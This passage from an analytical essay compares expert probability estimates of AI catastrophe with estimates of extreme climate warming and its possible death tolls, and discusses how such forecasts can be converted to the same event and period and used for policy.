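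Experts who are more familiar with the arguments for AI risk also tend to give higher estimates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, only 21% of whom had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an AI system reasons to seek power. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. The experts fell into two broad camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent.

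People who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about AI safety, so the correlation between reading and concern doesn't show that reading more would change the minds of the unconcerned. The skeptics in the 2023 debate project barely changed their estimates after eight weeks of reading and debate. Some experts may be unconcerned because they have never heard the arguments, but others know them well and find them weak.

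### Can such numbers guide policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in a 2024 essay that probabilities of AI extinction are too unreliable to inform policy. Insurers can count past car crashes and astronomers can calculate the paths of asteroids, but forecasters of AI extinction have only their own judgment.

A good forecasting record does little to validate such judgments, because ordinary scoring rules barely penalize errors about very unlikely events. A superforecaster could exaggerate every tiny risk a hundredfold and keep an excellent record. One common rule takes the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For an event with true probability p, a forecast of f adds an average penalty of (f − p)². A forecast of 1% when the true probability is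 0.01% is wrong by a factor of 100 but adds only about 0.0001. A forecast of 60% when the true probability is 50% adds 0.01, about a hundred times more.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that a government that restricts what people may do should give them reasons they can examine, and that one person's intuition is not such a reason. They preferred policies that make sense across a wide range of views about the risk.

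The usual reply is that a government cannot avoid probabilities by refusing to state them. Suppose a safety rule costs C and would remove a fraction f of the risk of a catastrophe whose harm is L. The rule is worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe exceeds

p* = C / (f × L)

A hypothetical rule would cost $100 billion and cut the risk of catastrophe by a tenth. If a catastrophe would kill 800 million people and the government values each life at a modest $1 million, the loss L is $800 trillion and the break-even probability p* is 0.125%. Ministers who reject the rule because of its cost are acting as if the risk were below 0.125%, whether or not they have estimated it.

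The reply is correct, but it does not make the estimates more reliable. How much their unreliability matters depends on the cost of the policy. For a rule that costs $1 billion and works equally well, p* is 0.00125%, far below every figure from the LEAP panel, so the disagreement among experts hardly matters. For the $100 billion rule, the panel's 2030 estimates fall on either side of p* (0.08% under slow progress and 1% under rapid progress). A halt to advanced AI that cost $50 trillion and halved the risk would have a p* of 12.5%. Whether that was worthwhile could depend on whether the government believed the panel or people like Hubinger. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strongest against drastic measures and weak against cheap ones, although the value of f is also a guess.

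The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) argues for caution by describing a taxi that reaches a drawbridge as it starts to open. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Hardly anyone would accept, and Häggström compares the driver's offer to the decision that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, faced over releasing GPT-5. The example shows that 1% is a large risk when the stakes are high enough. But Häggström assumes the 1% figure, while AI experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, and the benefits of a new AI system could be worth much more than five minutes.

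## How likely extreme warming is

Estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe rest mostly on expert opinion, but climate scientists can calculate part of the risk from climate change. They can estimate how likely the planet is to warm by 4°C, 5°C or more, based on how strongly temperature responds to carbon dioxide and how much carbon dioxide people will emit.

### Climate sensitivity and the evidence for it

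A doubling of carbon dioxide, for example from the preindustrial 280 parts per million (ppm) to 560, traps about 3.9 extra watts of heat for every square meter of the Earth's surface. The planet then warms until it sends that much more heat back to space, and climate sensitivity is the size of this eventual warming. If each degree of warming sends back an extra λ watts per square meter, the sensitivity is

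S = 3.9 / λ

If only the temperature changed, λ would be about 3.3 and the sensitivity only 1.2°C. But warmer air holds more water vapor, which also traps heat, and melting snow and ice uncover darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight. Both feedbacks reduce λ. Clouds are the hardest part of the problem because they both reflect sunlight and trap heat.

Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence*, combined three kinds of evidence. The first is the physics of individual feedbacks, studied with theory, satellites and detailed simulations. The second is thermometer records of warming since the nineteenth century, compared with the changes that caused it. The third is past climates, such as the last ice age, when the air held much less carbon dioxide. None is conclusive alone, and each depends on assumptions that nobody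 can prove.

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine them. It starts with a probability for each possible value of S, then multiplies it by the chance of seeing each piece of evidence if that value were true:

P(S | evidence) ∝ P(S) × P(processes | S) × P(recorded warming | S) × P(past climates | S)

The sign ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 100%. In the following example, with invented numbers, the sensitivity can take only three values, which start out equally likely:

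| Sensitivity | Processes | Recorded warming | Past climates | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.036 | 13% |
| 3°C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.216 | 78% |
| 5°C | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.024 | 9% |

Based on the recorded warming alone, the probability of 5°C would be 25%. Combining three pieces of weak evidence reduces it to 9%, and leaving out past climates would raise it to 20%. Multiplying the three kinds of evidence together is valid only if their errors are independent. If a mistaken assumption about clouds affected two of them, the calculation would count it twice and could make extreme warming look too unlikely.

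Sherwood and colleagues found a 66% probability that climate sensitivity is between 2.6°C and 3.9°C, and a 90% probability that it is between 2.3°C and 4.7°C. When they varied their assumptions, the 66% range stayed within 2.3–4.5°C. The latest IPCC assessment, published in 2021, has a best estimate of 3°C, the likely range (at least 66% probability) of 2.5–4°C that Ord cited, and a very likely range (at least 90%) of 2–5°C.

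In 1979, a US National Academy of Sciences panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney used a handful of early climate models to estimate 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. The best estimate has hardly moved in the four decades since. The IPCC's likely range was still as wide as Charney's in 2013, but it has since halved.

### Why the high end is harder to rule out

All three kinds of evidence are hard to reconcile with a sensitivity below 2°C. The upper end is less certain, partly because λ is in the denominator of the formula. If λ is 1.3, the sensitivity is 3.0°C. Raising λ by 0.5 lowers the sensitivity to 2.2°C, but lowering λ by 0.5 raises it to 4.9°C. Equal errors in the feedbacks therefore produce a much longer tail at the high end.

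The recorded warming is also a poor guide to the upper end because of aerosols, the fine particles from burning fuel that reflect sunlight and cool the planet. Scientists know much less about this cooling than about the warming from greenhouse gases. Take 1.2°C of warming, a push of 3.8 watts per square meter from greenhouse gases, 0.8 watts still flowing into the oceans, and an aerosol cooling of A watts. A rough estimate of the sensitivity is

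S = 3.9 × 1.2 / (3.8 − A − 0.8)

An aerosol cooling of 1.1 watts gives 2.5°C, while 1.8 watts gives 3.9°C, because stronger cooling has offset more warming.

Past climates provide the best evidence against very high climate sensitivity, because the planet's temperature had thousands of years to settle. During the last ice age, low carbon dioxide and large reflective ice sheets together cooled the planet about twice as strongly as a doubling of carbon dioxide warms it. A sensitivity of 5°C would therefore imply roughly 10°C of cooling. Most reconstructions show considerably less, so Sherwood and colleagues considered values above 4.5°C unlikely. This argument depends on ice age temperatures, which researchers reconstruct from indirect traces such as the chemistry of fossil shells.

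### The dispute over a higher sensitivity

James Hansen, a climate scientist at Columbia University whose early model was among those Charney's panel used, thinks the IPCC's best estimate is much too low. Scientific American's *Earth Reacts to Greenhouse Gases More Strongly Than We Thought* describes a paper in which he and his co-authors estimated the sensitivity at about 4.8°C. They relied largely on ancient climates because they doubted that climate models represent all the feedbacks accurately. In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, Hansen and Kharecha (2025) claimed more than 99% confidence that the sensitivity is substantially above 3°C. In *Yes, 2026 is on Track to be the Hottest Year*, Hansen gives a range of 4–5°C that he says four independent methods support.

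Hansen and Kharecha also argue that aerosol cooling grew stronger between 1970 and 2005, contrary to the IPCC's best estimate. This would explain how a very sensitive planet could have warmed so steadily. But the same temperature record also fits weaker aerosol cooling and a lower sensitivity, so it cannot confirm both claims. Other climate scientists have placed Hansen's results at the high end of mainstream estimates without ruling them out. That seems fair, but 99% confidence is hard to justify when the results depend so heavily on the temperature of the last ice age.

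Recent warming has made the dispute more urgent. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research removed known natural influences from the temperature record and found warming of about 0.35°C per decade over the past ten years, compared with an average of just under 0.2°C per decade between 1970 and 2015 (*Significant acceleration of global warming since 2015*, 2026). Sinclair (2026), in *Big if True*, reports a later paper that found 0.40°C per decade for 2011–2025, while the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather had mentioned 0.26–0.28°C in July.

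Sinclair is wary of the highest figure because 2011–2025 includes the strong El Niño of 2015–16, a natural warming of the Pacific that raised global temperatures sharply. He adds that climate scientist Andrew Dessler wanted perhaps 30 years of data before drawing firm conclusions about acceleration. RealClimate (2026), a blog run by climate scientists, accepts some evidence of acceleration but calls for better ways to predict future warming from it. Even a confirmed acceleration would not prove Hansen right about sensitivity, because countries have been cleaning up their air, and removing aerosols that cool the planet would speed up warming even if sensitivity were 3°C.

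Satellite measurements of the heat entering and leaving the planet could better distinguish between these explanations. *Just when you thought it couldn't get worse* (Connor, 2026) describes a study by Gergana Gyuleva and three colleagues, who concluded that natural variability had held down surface temperatures and made earlier estimates of the climate's response too low. Thierry (2026) summarizes their result as about 25% more warming than in current projections. Raising the IPCC's best estimate of 3°C by 25% gives 3.75°C, which is still below Hansen's range. This comparison is rough, because warming over decades and eventual warming may not rise in proportion.

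A modest amount of trust in Hansen is enough to change the tail. The IPCC's range leaves about a 5% chance that the sensitivity is above 5°C. Suppose someone gives Hansen a 20% chance of being right, and takes his view to imply a 25% chance of a value above 5°C. The combined probability is

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 25% = 9%

This person still thinks the IPCC is probably right, but the chance of an extreme sensitivity has almost doubled.

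### From sensitivity to warming

Each doubling of carbon dioxide adds about the same amount of warming, so the eventual warming at a concentration of C parts per million is

warming = S × log₂(C / 280)

The logarithm counts the doublings since preindustrial times. At 700 ppm there have been 1.32, which gives these results:

sensitivity of 3°C: 3 × 1.32 = 4.0°C

sensitivity of 5°C: 5 × 1.32 = 6.6°C

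Warming of 6°C at 700 ppm requires a climate sensitivity of just over 4.5°C. If the probability outside the IPCC's ranges is split evenly between the two ends, the chance is about 17% for a sensitivity above 4°C and 5% for one above 5°C. The chance of at least 6°C of warming is therefore between 5% and 17%. Some economists base their case for cutting emissions on the risk of such extreme warming.

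But this is equilibrium warming, and much of it takes centuries to arrive because the deep ocean heats up slowly. If carbon dioxide rose by 1% a year, it would double in about 70 years. The IPCC's best estimate of the warming by then is 1.8°C, or 60% of the eventual 3°C. The delay is longer when the sensitivity is higher, so the difference in warming between sensitivities of 3°C and 5°C would be much smaller in 2100 than in 2500.

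An estimate "by 2100" therefore leaves out a large part of the tail. The formula's probability of 6.6°C of warming isn't directly comparable with a forecast for this century. That probability also depends on the concentration staying at 700 ppm for centuries. If emissions stopped, the oceans and land would gradually absorb some of the carbon dioxide, and the planet would not reach the full equilibrium warming for the peak concentration.

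### Where emissions are heading

In its latest official projection, from October 2026, the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies. Warming would be 2.6°C if countries fully deliver their latest pledges, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) also projected 2.8°C under current policies, down from 3.1°C a year earlier, but gave a lower range of 2.3–2.5°C if the pledges made by then were fully delivered. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), an independent analysis, projects 2.7°C under current policies.

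These are central estimates, and the tail lies above them. For that, researchers run a climate model many times on the same emissions with different assumptions about how the planet responds. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, did this for a new set of scenarios that modeling groups will use for the next IPCC assessment. He ran 841 versions of a simple model that match the IPCC's range for sensitivity and the warming so far. Four of the seven scenarios are:

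| Scenario | What it assumes | Warming in 2100 (5–95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back climate policy | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4°C) |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9°C) |
| Low | Governments aim to keep warming likely below 2°C | 1.8°C (1.3–2.7°C) |
| Very low | Warming passes 1.5°C by as little as plausible | 1.6°C (1.1–2.5°C) |

The medium scenario has about a 3% chance of reaching 4°C by 2100. The chance rises to about 25% by 2150, and eventually to around 50% if emissions continue. Some of this increase is delayed warming from earlier emissions, and some comes from emissions after 2100. In the high scenario, the chance of exceeding 4°C by 2150 is about 60%, and about 20% of the runs reach 5°C by then. Moving the end date by 50 years can change the chance of extreme warming more than switching between these two emissions scenarios.

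The new high scenario is far milder than its predecessors. The highest scenarios in the previous three rounds of IPCC assessments led to 4.6–4.9°C of warming by 2100 when Hausfather ran them through the same model. The most recent, SSP5-8.5, had twice the new high scenario's total carbon dioxide emissions between 2024 and 2100. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) call emissions that high implausible because renewable energy has become cheaper, countries have adopted climate policies, and recent emissions have grown more slowly. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that emissions have risen by an average of 0.8% a year since 2016, compared with 1.7% between 1990 and 2015.

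Progress in reducing emissions explains only part of the drop. SSP5-8.5 leads to about 1.7°C more warming than current policies, and Hausfather attributes only about 0.7°C of that difference to such progress. The rest is there because SSP5-8.5 was never very likely, so researchers and journalists who treated it as the expected future overestimated the chance of extreme warming from the beginning.

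Turning scenarios into one overall probability requires a weight for each, and Van Vuuren and colleagues deliberately provide none. They call plausibility a subjective judgment and say that researchers do not agree on the assumptions needed to assign probabilities. A reader has to supply the weights. Suppose the high scenario gets 10%, the medium 60%, and paths with much lower emissions the remaining 30%. Judging by the spread of Hausfather's runs, the high scenario has roughly a 15% chance of exceeding 4°C by 2100. The low paths add almost nothing, so the overall chances of exceeding 4°C are about

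by 2100: 0.1 × 15% + 0.6 × 3% = 3.3%

by 2150: 0.1 × 60% + 0.6 × 25% = 21%

The projections that Willis and colleagues used for the US government put the chance of exceeding 4°C this century below 1%, while Halstead's estimate was about 5%. Estimates can easily differ this much because small changes to the middle of a distribution have large effects on its tail. *Overlooked Climate Feedback Loops Could Make Global Warming 30% Worse* (Lapointe, 2026) reports a study of the greenhouse gases that warming releases from wetlands, thawing ground and wildfires. Most models leave out these emissions, which could add 0.2–0.4°C by 2100. Adding 0.3°C to every run of the medium scenario would raise the chance of exceeding 4°C by 2100 from about 3% to about 9%, assuming the upper half of the runs follows a bell curve.

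A higher climate sensitivity would raise it further, because Hausfather matched his runs to the IPCC's range. The World Climate Research Programme's *cmip7 scenarios explainer* also warns that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 under the new high scenario. Extreme warming this century is less likely than it seemed when SSP5-8.5 was the standard high scenario, but a few percent is still a reasonable estimate. The chance over the next 150 years is several times larger.

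All of these figures are probabilities of reaching a given temperature. Like the warming projections in the US government's assessment, they don't include the chance that this temperature would cause a global catastrophe. The scenarios can't be used to estimate that chance, because Van Vuuren and colleagues assume that climate damage doesn't affect the populations and economies producing the emissions. Estimating a death toll requires separate evidence about how each temperature would affect harvests, health and governments.

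## How many deaths extreme warming could cause

The strongest evidence on deaths from warming is about deaths that have already happened. Spratt (2026), in *Could Four Billion People Die at 3°C?*, cites the Lancet Countdown, an annual review of health and climate change, which put heat-related deaths at an average of 546,000 a year in 2012–21. Global warming did not cause all of them. A global catastrophe would involve almost 300 times as many deaths, about 160 million a year for five years. Extending the trend in heat deaths will not give a number that high, so estimates of catastrophic death tolls depend on assumptions about famine, disease and war.

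### *Climate Endgame* and the reply to it

*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argued that climate researchers had neglected the worst outcomes. It defined extreme climate change as warming of 3°C or more by 2100. It defined "global decimation" as the loss of 10% of the world's population and "global catastrophe" as the loss of 25%, both with severe disruption of critical systems such as food supply. The deaths could occur over years or decades, so these definitions cover slow disasters that a five-year count misses.

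Their evidence of neglect came from a software search of the text of IPCC reports, which found that warming of 3°C or more received less attention than its likelihood justified. Luke Kemp, the lead author, later reported in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* (2023) that fewer than 10% of the reports' mentions of temperature rise refer to 3°C or above. Yet over 60% of the IPCC authors who answered a survey by *Nature* expected at least that much warming by the end of the century. Research on deaths is even scarcer. One review of 2,143 papers on health and climate found that only 189 discussed extreme health effects or wider breakdowns such as famine and conflict.

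Kemp and colleagues blamed this partly on the Paris Agreement, which drew research toward its targets of 1.5°C and 2°C, and partly on a culture in which scientists avoid sounding alarmist. They proposed studying the most extreme long-term states of the climate, including tipping points that set off others; the routes to mass death, which they expected to be mainly famine, extreme weather, conflict and insect-borne diseases; and why some societies break down under pressure. They also proposed combining the results with other dangers, such as nuclear war, in "integrated catastrophe assessments", and wanted the IPCC to write a special report on catastrophic climate change. Their paper does not forecast how many people would die.

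Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that researchers should study catastrophic climate scenarios, but warned that exaggerating their likelihood has its own dangers. They thought the IPCC and public debate already gave these scenarios too much prominence, especially the very high emissions path RCP 8.5. Kemp and colleagues answered in *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022) that how often the IPCC uses high-emissions scenarios is a poor measure of how well it assesses catastrophic risk.

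The two sides were mostly measuring different things. Burgess and his co-authors were right that the high-emissions scenario RCP 8.5 and its successor were never very likely. But a government can learn little from a study of wheat yields at 5°C about whether food riots would follow, and even hundreds of such studies might not address mass death. Kemp and his co-authors were right about this gap in the research, and it matters at 3°C, which is close to the central projection for 2100 under current policies.

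### The death tolls in *Planetary Solvency*

The most widely quoted death tolls come from actuaries. Trust, Saye and colleagues (2025), in *Planetary Solvency*, a report from Britain's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries and the University of Exeter, proposed that governments manage climate risk as insurers manage the risk of insolvency. An appendix contains this severity scale, which also has columns for nature and society:

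| Rating | Deaths | Lost economic output | Warming by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Over 80 million | 1% or more | Below 1.5°C, after at most a small overshoot |
| Severe | Over 400 million | 5% or more | 1.5°C, after an overshoot |
| Decimation | Over 800 million | 10% or more | No more than 2°C |
| Catastrophic | Over 2 billion | 25% or more | 2°C or more |
| Extreme | Over 4 billion | 50% or more | 3°C or more |

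On a second scale, for probability, "possible" means 40–60%, "likely" 60–90% and "highly likely" at least 90%. Trust and colleagues used these scales to rate catastrophic warming before 2050 as highly likely and extreme warming as possible to likely. They rated economic losses at the decimation or catastrophic level as possible, and social breakdown between the severe and decimation levels as possible to likely. They gave no rating for deaths, because there is so little research to base one on.

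The report therefore contains no probability that 2 billion or 4 billion people will die. To find one, a reader has to assume that the warming in the last column of the table causes the deaths in the second column of the same row. Trust and colleagues warned against this, writing that a catastrophic level of warming does not mean an immediate catastrophe in deaths or economic output. They rated the present climate as severe but present mortality as limited. Even the mortality rating is odd if taken literally, because the lowest level on the scale starts at 80 million deaths.

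Many people still read the row as linking a level of warming to a number of deaths. In climatetippingpoints.info's *Fact-Check* (2026), the climate scientist David Armstrong McKay describes how newspapers reported the numbers as estimates and how the activist Roger Hallam co-founded a campaign called 4 Billion Dead. According to Hallam, a court trying Just Stop Oil activists accepted 4 billion deaths at 3°C as an agreed fact. One of the report's authors told Armstrong McKay that the death figures weren't based on any specific scientific analysis, but were a hypothetical worst case for testing the method that more detailed studies were meant to replace.

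Spratt tried to find out where the figures came from. A colleague heard that the source was *Climate Endgame*, but Kemp denied it. Part of the scale does seem to come from that paper. Trust and colleagues say they adapted its terms, and its thresholds for decimation and catastrophe were also 10% and 25%. *Climate Endgame* uses those percentages to define how many deaths would count as decimation or catastrophe, but in a table beside 2°C of warming they looked like a prediction.

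Spratt's best guess is that the authors reused percentages of lost output as percentages of people killed. The two don't necessarily move together. American output fell by about 30% between 1929 and 1933, but death rates did not rise.

The 50% loss of output also has a weak basis. It comes from a reverse stress test, in which an insurer asks what would ruin it and works backwards. Here, the actuaries pick a temperature at which the economy is ruined, such as 4°C or 5°C, and draw a curve up to it from today's small losses. The loss at 3°C then depends mainly on the temperature they picked. Spratt found that other choices would have given 30% or 80%. The actuaries placed ruin near 4°C partly on the claim that most assets would become uninsurable. The only footnote for that claim led to an insurance executive's remark about basement shops in New York and Mumbai.

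The probabilities of warming are also questionable. Trust and colleagues judged them from published science and did no new research. They rated 3°C of warming by 2050 "possible to likely", or 40–90%, which is far too high. The planet would have to warm by almost 0.7°C per decade to get there from the 1.3°C they gave for the present, and the highest recent estimate of the current rate is 0.40°C per decade.

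The actuaries argue in their defense that a risk manager should not wait for proof. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive a loss expected once in 200 years, and Trust and colleagues think governments should plan for climate change in a similar way. This is a good reason to examine a world with 4 billion deaths, but it is not evidence that such a world is 40% likely. An insurer that treated its stress test as a forecast would set its premiums far too high.

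The institute has since published two successors. In *Parasol Lost*, Trust, Bettis and colleagues (2026) argue that climate sensitivity may be near the top of the IPCC's range. They call warming above 2°C before 2050 likely, down from "highly likely" a year earlier. In the foreword, David King describes mass mortality as likely if warming goes unchecked, but he does not say how many deaths he means. *Tipping into the wild unknown* (Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, 2026) extends the approach to biodiversity loss.

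### Other estimates in the billions

Spratt reports that Joshua Pearce and Richard Parncutt reviewed earlier studies and arrived at a "1,000-ton rule", under which every 1,000 tons of carbon that people burn causes one future premature death. By this rule, a trillion tons would cause a billion deaths, which is their central estimate for 2°C of warming over roughly a century. Their range is 300 million to 3 billion. For 3°C, Spratt scales the range up to between 450 million and 4.5 billion deaths, but points out that the rule assumes each ton does equal harm and rests on conditions unlike those of the late twenty-first century.

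Even 4.5 billion deaths would come too slowly to meet the five-year definition of a global catastrophe if they were spread evenly over a century. But 2.25 billion people, or 28% of today's population, would die within 50 years, which exceeds the higher threshold in *Climate Endgame*. Spratt suspects that 4 billion deaths at 3°C would take about a thousand years, as the sea covered coasts and river deltas. People would have time to move, and most of those at risk have not been born yet.

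Catherine Richards and colleagues estimated that very high warming could kill billions of people by cutting food production. The main objection is that their calculation holds the area of farmland constant, although farmers could plant crops in places that are now too cold. That would make up for some of the lost harvest, but Baum (2024), in *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk*, notes that regions with tolerable temperatures might have poor soil, steep terrain or the wrong weather for farming. The estimate is probably too high for the warming it assumes, but correcting it would require a model of where people could farm, how quickly they could start and who would be allowed to move there.

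Other figures are informal judgments. In 2019 Johan Rockström, director of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and a co-author of *Climate Endgame*, told The Guardian that he found it hard to see how a world 4°C warmer could support eight billion people, "or maybe even half of that". According to climatetippingpoints.info, such remarks are worth hearing but are not projections. They also concern how many people the Earth could support, which does not translate directly into deaths because a population can also shrink through lower birth rates.

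### From failed harvests to mass death

Researchers have studied food shortages more than any other way that warming could cause mass death. Agronomists can measure how heat damages crops. Rice yields, for example, fall when the temperature passes 35°C during flowering, and the damage becomes critical at 37°C. Models that combine such effects with projected weather can estimate how often harvests would fail. Kemp and colleagues cite a study of the four leading maize regions in which the yearly chance of losing more than 10% of production is 7% at 2°C of warming and 86% at 4°C.

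The difference is larger than it looks, because stored grain can cover one bad year more easily than several. If each year's harvest is independent of the last, the chances of two and of five bad years in a row are:

at 2°C: 0.07² = 0.5% and 0.07⁵ = 0.0002%

at 4°C: 0.86² = 74% and 0.86⁵ = 47%

A run of five bad harvests would be very unlikely at 2°C of warming, but about as likely as not at 4°C unless farmers adapted by changing crops or moving production.

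The next step, from poor harvests to hunger, has been partly measured. The Lancet Countdown associated the increase in heatwaves and droughts between 1981–2010 and 2023 with 124 million more people suffering moderate or severe food insecurity. But food insecurity includes skipping meals, and most people who experience it survive. A global shortage would kill far more people if exporting countries kept their grain, and far fewer if people in rich countries ate less meat, freeing land now used to feed animals. No one has observed how governments would respond to repeated failures of several major harvests, so this part of the estimate relies on judgment.

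Hunger could then lead to war. Kemp reports that climate change can worsen or trigger conflict where governments are weak and ethnic groups are already divided, but researchers do not know how this would change at higher temperatures. In one scenario with high emissions and rapid population growth, about 2 billion people would live by 2070 in areas with an average annual temperature above 29°C, compared with 30 million today. Kemp and colleagues found a striking overlap between these areas and the states ranked most unstable in 2021, though that ranking is a poor guide to which governments will be weak in 2070.

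History suggests that the state of a society can matter more than the size of the shock. The Maya city-state of Caracol went through two similar droughts. It survived the first with few signs of breakdown, but the second coincided with a rapid and lasting crisis. Kemp thinks this was mainly because war and inequality had already divided the city by then. If social conditions matter this much, past societies are a limited guide to modern ones, which can ship food across oceans but can also fight with nuclear weapons.

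The last link, from conflict to deaths, would be most lethal in a nuclear war. Kemp cites estimates of more than five billion casualties from a full-scale exchange. Those estimates come from models of weapons, smoke and crops, and don't cover how likely a food crisis is to start such a war. Richards and colleagues drew on 41 papers to map the connections between climate change, hunger, conflict, emigration and death, in what Kemp calls perhaps the best study of these cascades so far. Such a map helps show which connections have evidence behind them, but it doesn't give the probability that hunger leads to conflict.

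The judged links dominate any calculation. Suppose that at 4°C a run of bad harvests is certain, and that three further steps have to follow: governments hoard food, famine spreads beyond the reach of aid, and a major war breaks out. If an expert can say only that each step has a probability between 5% and 50%, given the one before, the probability of the whole chain is between

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0125%

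and

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

The two ends of the range differ by a factor of 1,000, and better crop models would not bring them closer. This is only one chain of events, however. A famine severe enough to kill 800 million people would not require a war, and other chains could start with disease or migration, so the total probability of catastrophe would be higher than that of any single chain.

### Does uncertainty raise the risk?

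Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, thinks uncertainty this large is itself a reason for concern. He argues that when researchers are very unsure how many people a hazard would kill, they cannot rule out a death toll above a severity threshold of 10% of humanity, as they could if they were sure it would kill about 1%.

Suppose two forecasters both give a median estimate that a certain amount of warming would kill 1% of the population. The first is about two-thirds confident that the true figure is within a factor of two of 1%, and the second is equally confident that it is within a factor of five. If their beliefs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the first gives a 0.05% chance of a global catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the population, and the second gives an 8% chance. The second estimate is more than 150 times as high only because that forecaster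 is less certain about the death toll.

The effect depends on where the central estimate lies. If both forecasters' central estimate were 20% of the population, which is above the threshold, the less certain forecaster would give the lower probability of catastrophe, 67% compared with 84%. Baum also recognizes that extra uncertainty may consist entirely of milder outcomes. His argument probably holds for climate change, because most central estimates are well below the threshold and the unknowns, such as war, could make the toll much worse. But it does not show how wide the forecasters' range should be, and the 8% follows entirely from choosing a factor of five.

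Baum also disputes the idea that climate change, unlike nuclear winter, lacks a credible mechanism for catastrophe, a contrast drawn by SJ Beard and colleagues. The early case for nuclear winter was no stronger. A simple model in 1983 predicted up to 35°C of cooling, while later models predicted around 10°C. The astronomer Carl Sagan's influential 1983 article based its claims about crops on private communication with two people. Baum argues that the extreme versions of both hazards have a simple mechanism, unbearable heat or cold, while the moderate versions need a long chain of social failures to cause catastrophe. Moderate warming is much more likely than extreme warming, so these poorly understood chains may account for much of the risk.

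John Halstead addresses a narrower question, the direct existential risk from climate change. He argues that this risk is very small, partly because the most extreme temperatures have become so unlikely. Baum and Kemp both object to Ord's related argument that people could still live in some regions even after enormous warming, because habitable land does not guarantee that anyone would maintain a society there. Their objection is sound, but temperatures that extreme are so improbable that the possibility of society failing in habitable regions can add only a little to the total risk.

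Halstead's conclusion also leaves out indirect routes, which Kemp considers the only realistic ones. In a scenario Kemp invented, the world reaches 4°C by 2075 and governments spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. A nuclear war ends the spraying, and the warming it had held back arrives within decades. A laboratory accident releases a modified smallpox virus, and the survivors, who lack easily reached fossil fuels, never rebuild industry. Each added event makes this scenario less likely, but many other scenarios could end the same way, and nobody has worked out how to add up their probabilities.

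Halstead and Baum can both be right, because warming could have a 1% chance of killing a tenth of humanity and almost no chance of killing everyone. That would make it a serious global catastrophic risk but a very small direct existential one. Baum's rule is that researchers should count climate change as a more than trivial risk of global catastrophe until evidence rules this out. The rule gives governments a reason to fund the research that Kemp and his co-authors proposed. It can't be used to rank climate change against another hazard because, as Baum points out, two hazards can both qualify and still differ enormously in size.

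## Converting the estimates to the same event and period

Published estimates differ in event, period, conditions and attribution. Arithmetic can remove some of these differences, but every conversion adds an assumption, and sometimes the assumption affects the result more than the original estimate does.

### From ten years to a century

Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade above 10%. Taking exactly 10% and a constant hazard rate, the risk per year is

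1 − 0.9^(1/10) = 1.05%

If that rate continued for the 74 years to 2100, the total would be

1 − 0.9^(74/10) = 54%

If all the risk comes from one transition during the next ten years, the total stays at 10%. Hubinger's figure alone is not enough to determine which of these is right.

Forecasts for several dates are more helpful, because they show how the rate changes. These are the average yearly rates of AI catastrophe implied by the medians of the 2022 tournament and the 2026 expert panel:

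| Forecast | Up to 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel, slow AI progress | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| Panel, rapid AI progress | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| Tournament, AI experts | 0.04% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| Tournament, superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.04% | 0.03% |

All four rates fall after 2050 but stay well above zero, so these forecasts lie between a constant state risk and a single transition. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) does the same calculation for genetically engineered pandemics that kill more than 1% of humanity. The tournament's experts gave such a pandemic a 10.25% chance by 2100. Spread evenly, that would be 0.14% a year, but their answers for earlier dates imply 0.35% a year between 2030 and 2050 and only 0.05% after that. Clancy calls this weak evidence because the forecasters disagreed so much, and the same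 caution applies to the AI rates.

The tournament's follow-up survey also asked about 2200. Hadshar reports that, if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, the superforecasters' median probability of human extinction rose from 1% by 2100 to 3% by 2200, while the experts' rose only from 6% to 7%. At a constant annual risk, the superforecasters' figure for 2200 would have been between 2.3% and 4.3%, and the experts' between 13% and 24%, depending on whether the risk began in 2022 or 2070. The superforecasters therefore answered roughly as if the risk were constant, and the experts as if nearly all of it came with the transition to artificial general intelligence.

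Climate risk breaks the constant-rate assumption in the opposite way, because it grows as warming accumulates. Suppose the risk of a climate catastrophe over the next century is 1%. Dividing by ten gives 0.1% for the next decade. If the hazard rate instead doubles every 25 years, the share of the century's risk that falls in the first ten years is

(2^0.4 − 1) / (2^4 − 1) = 2.1%

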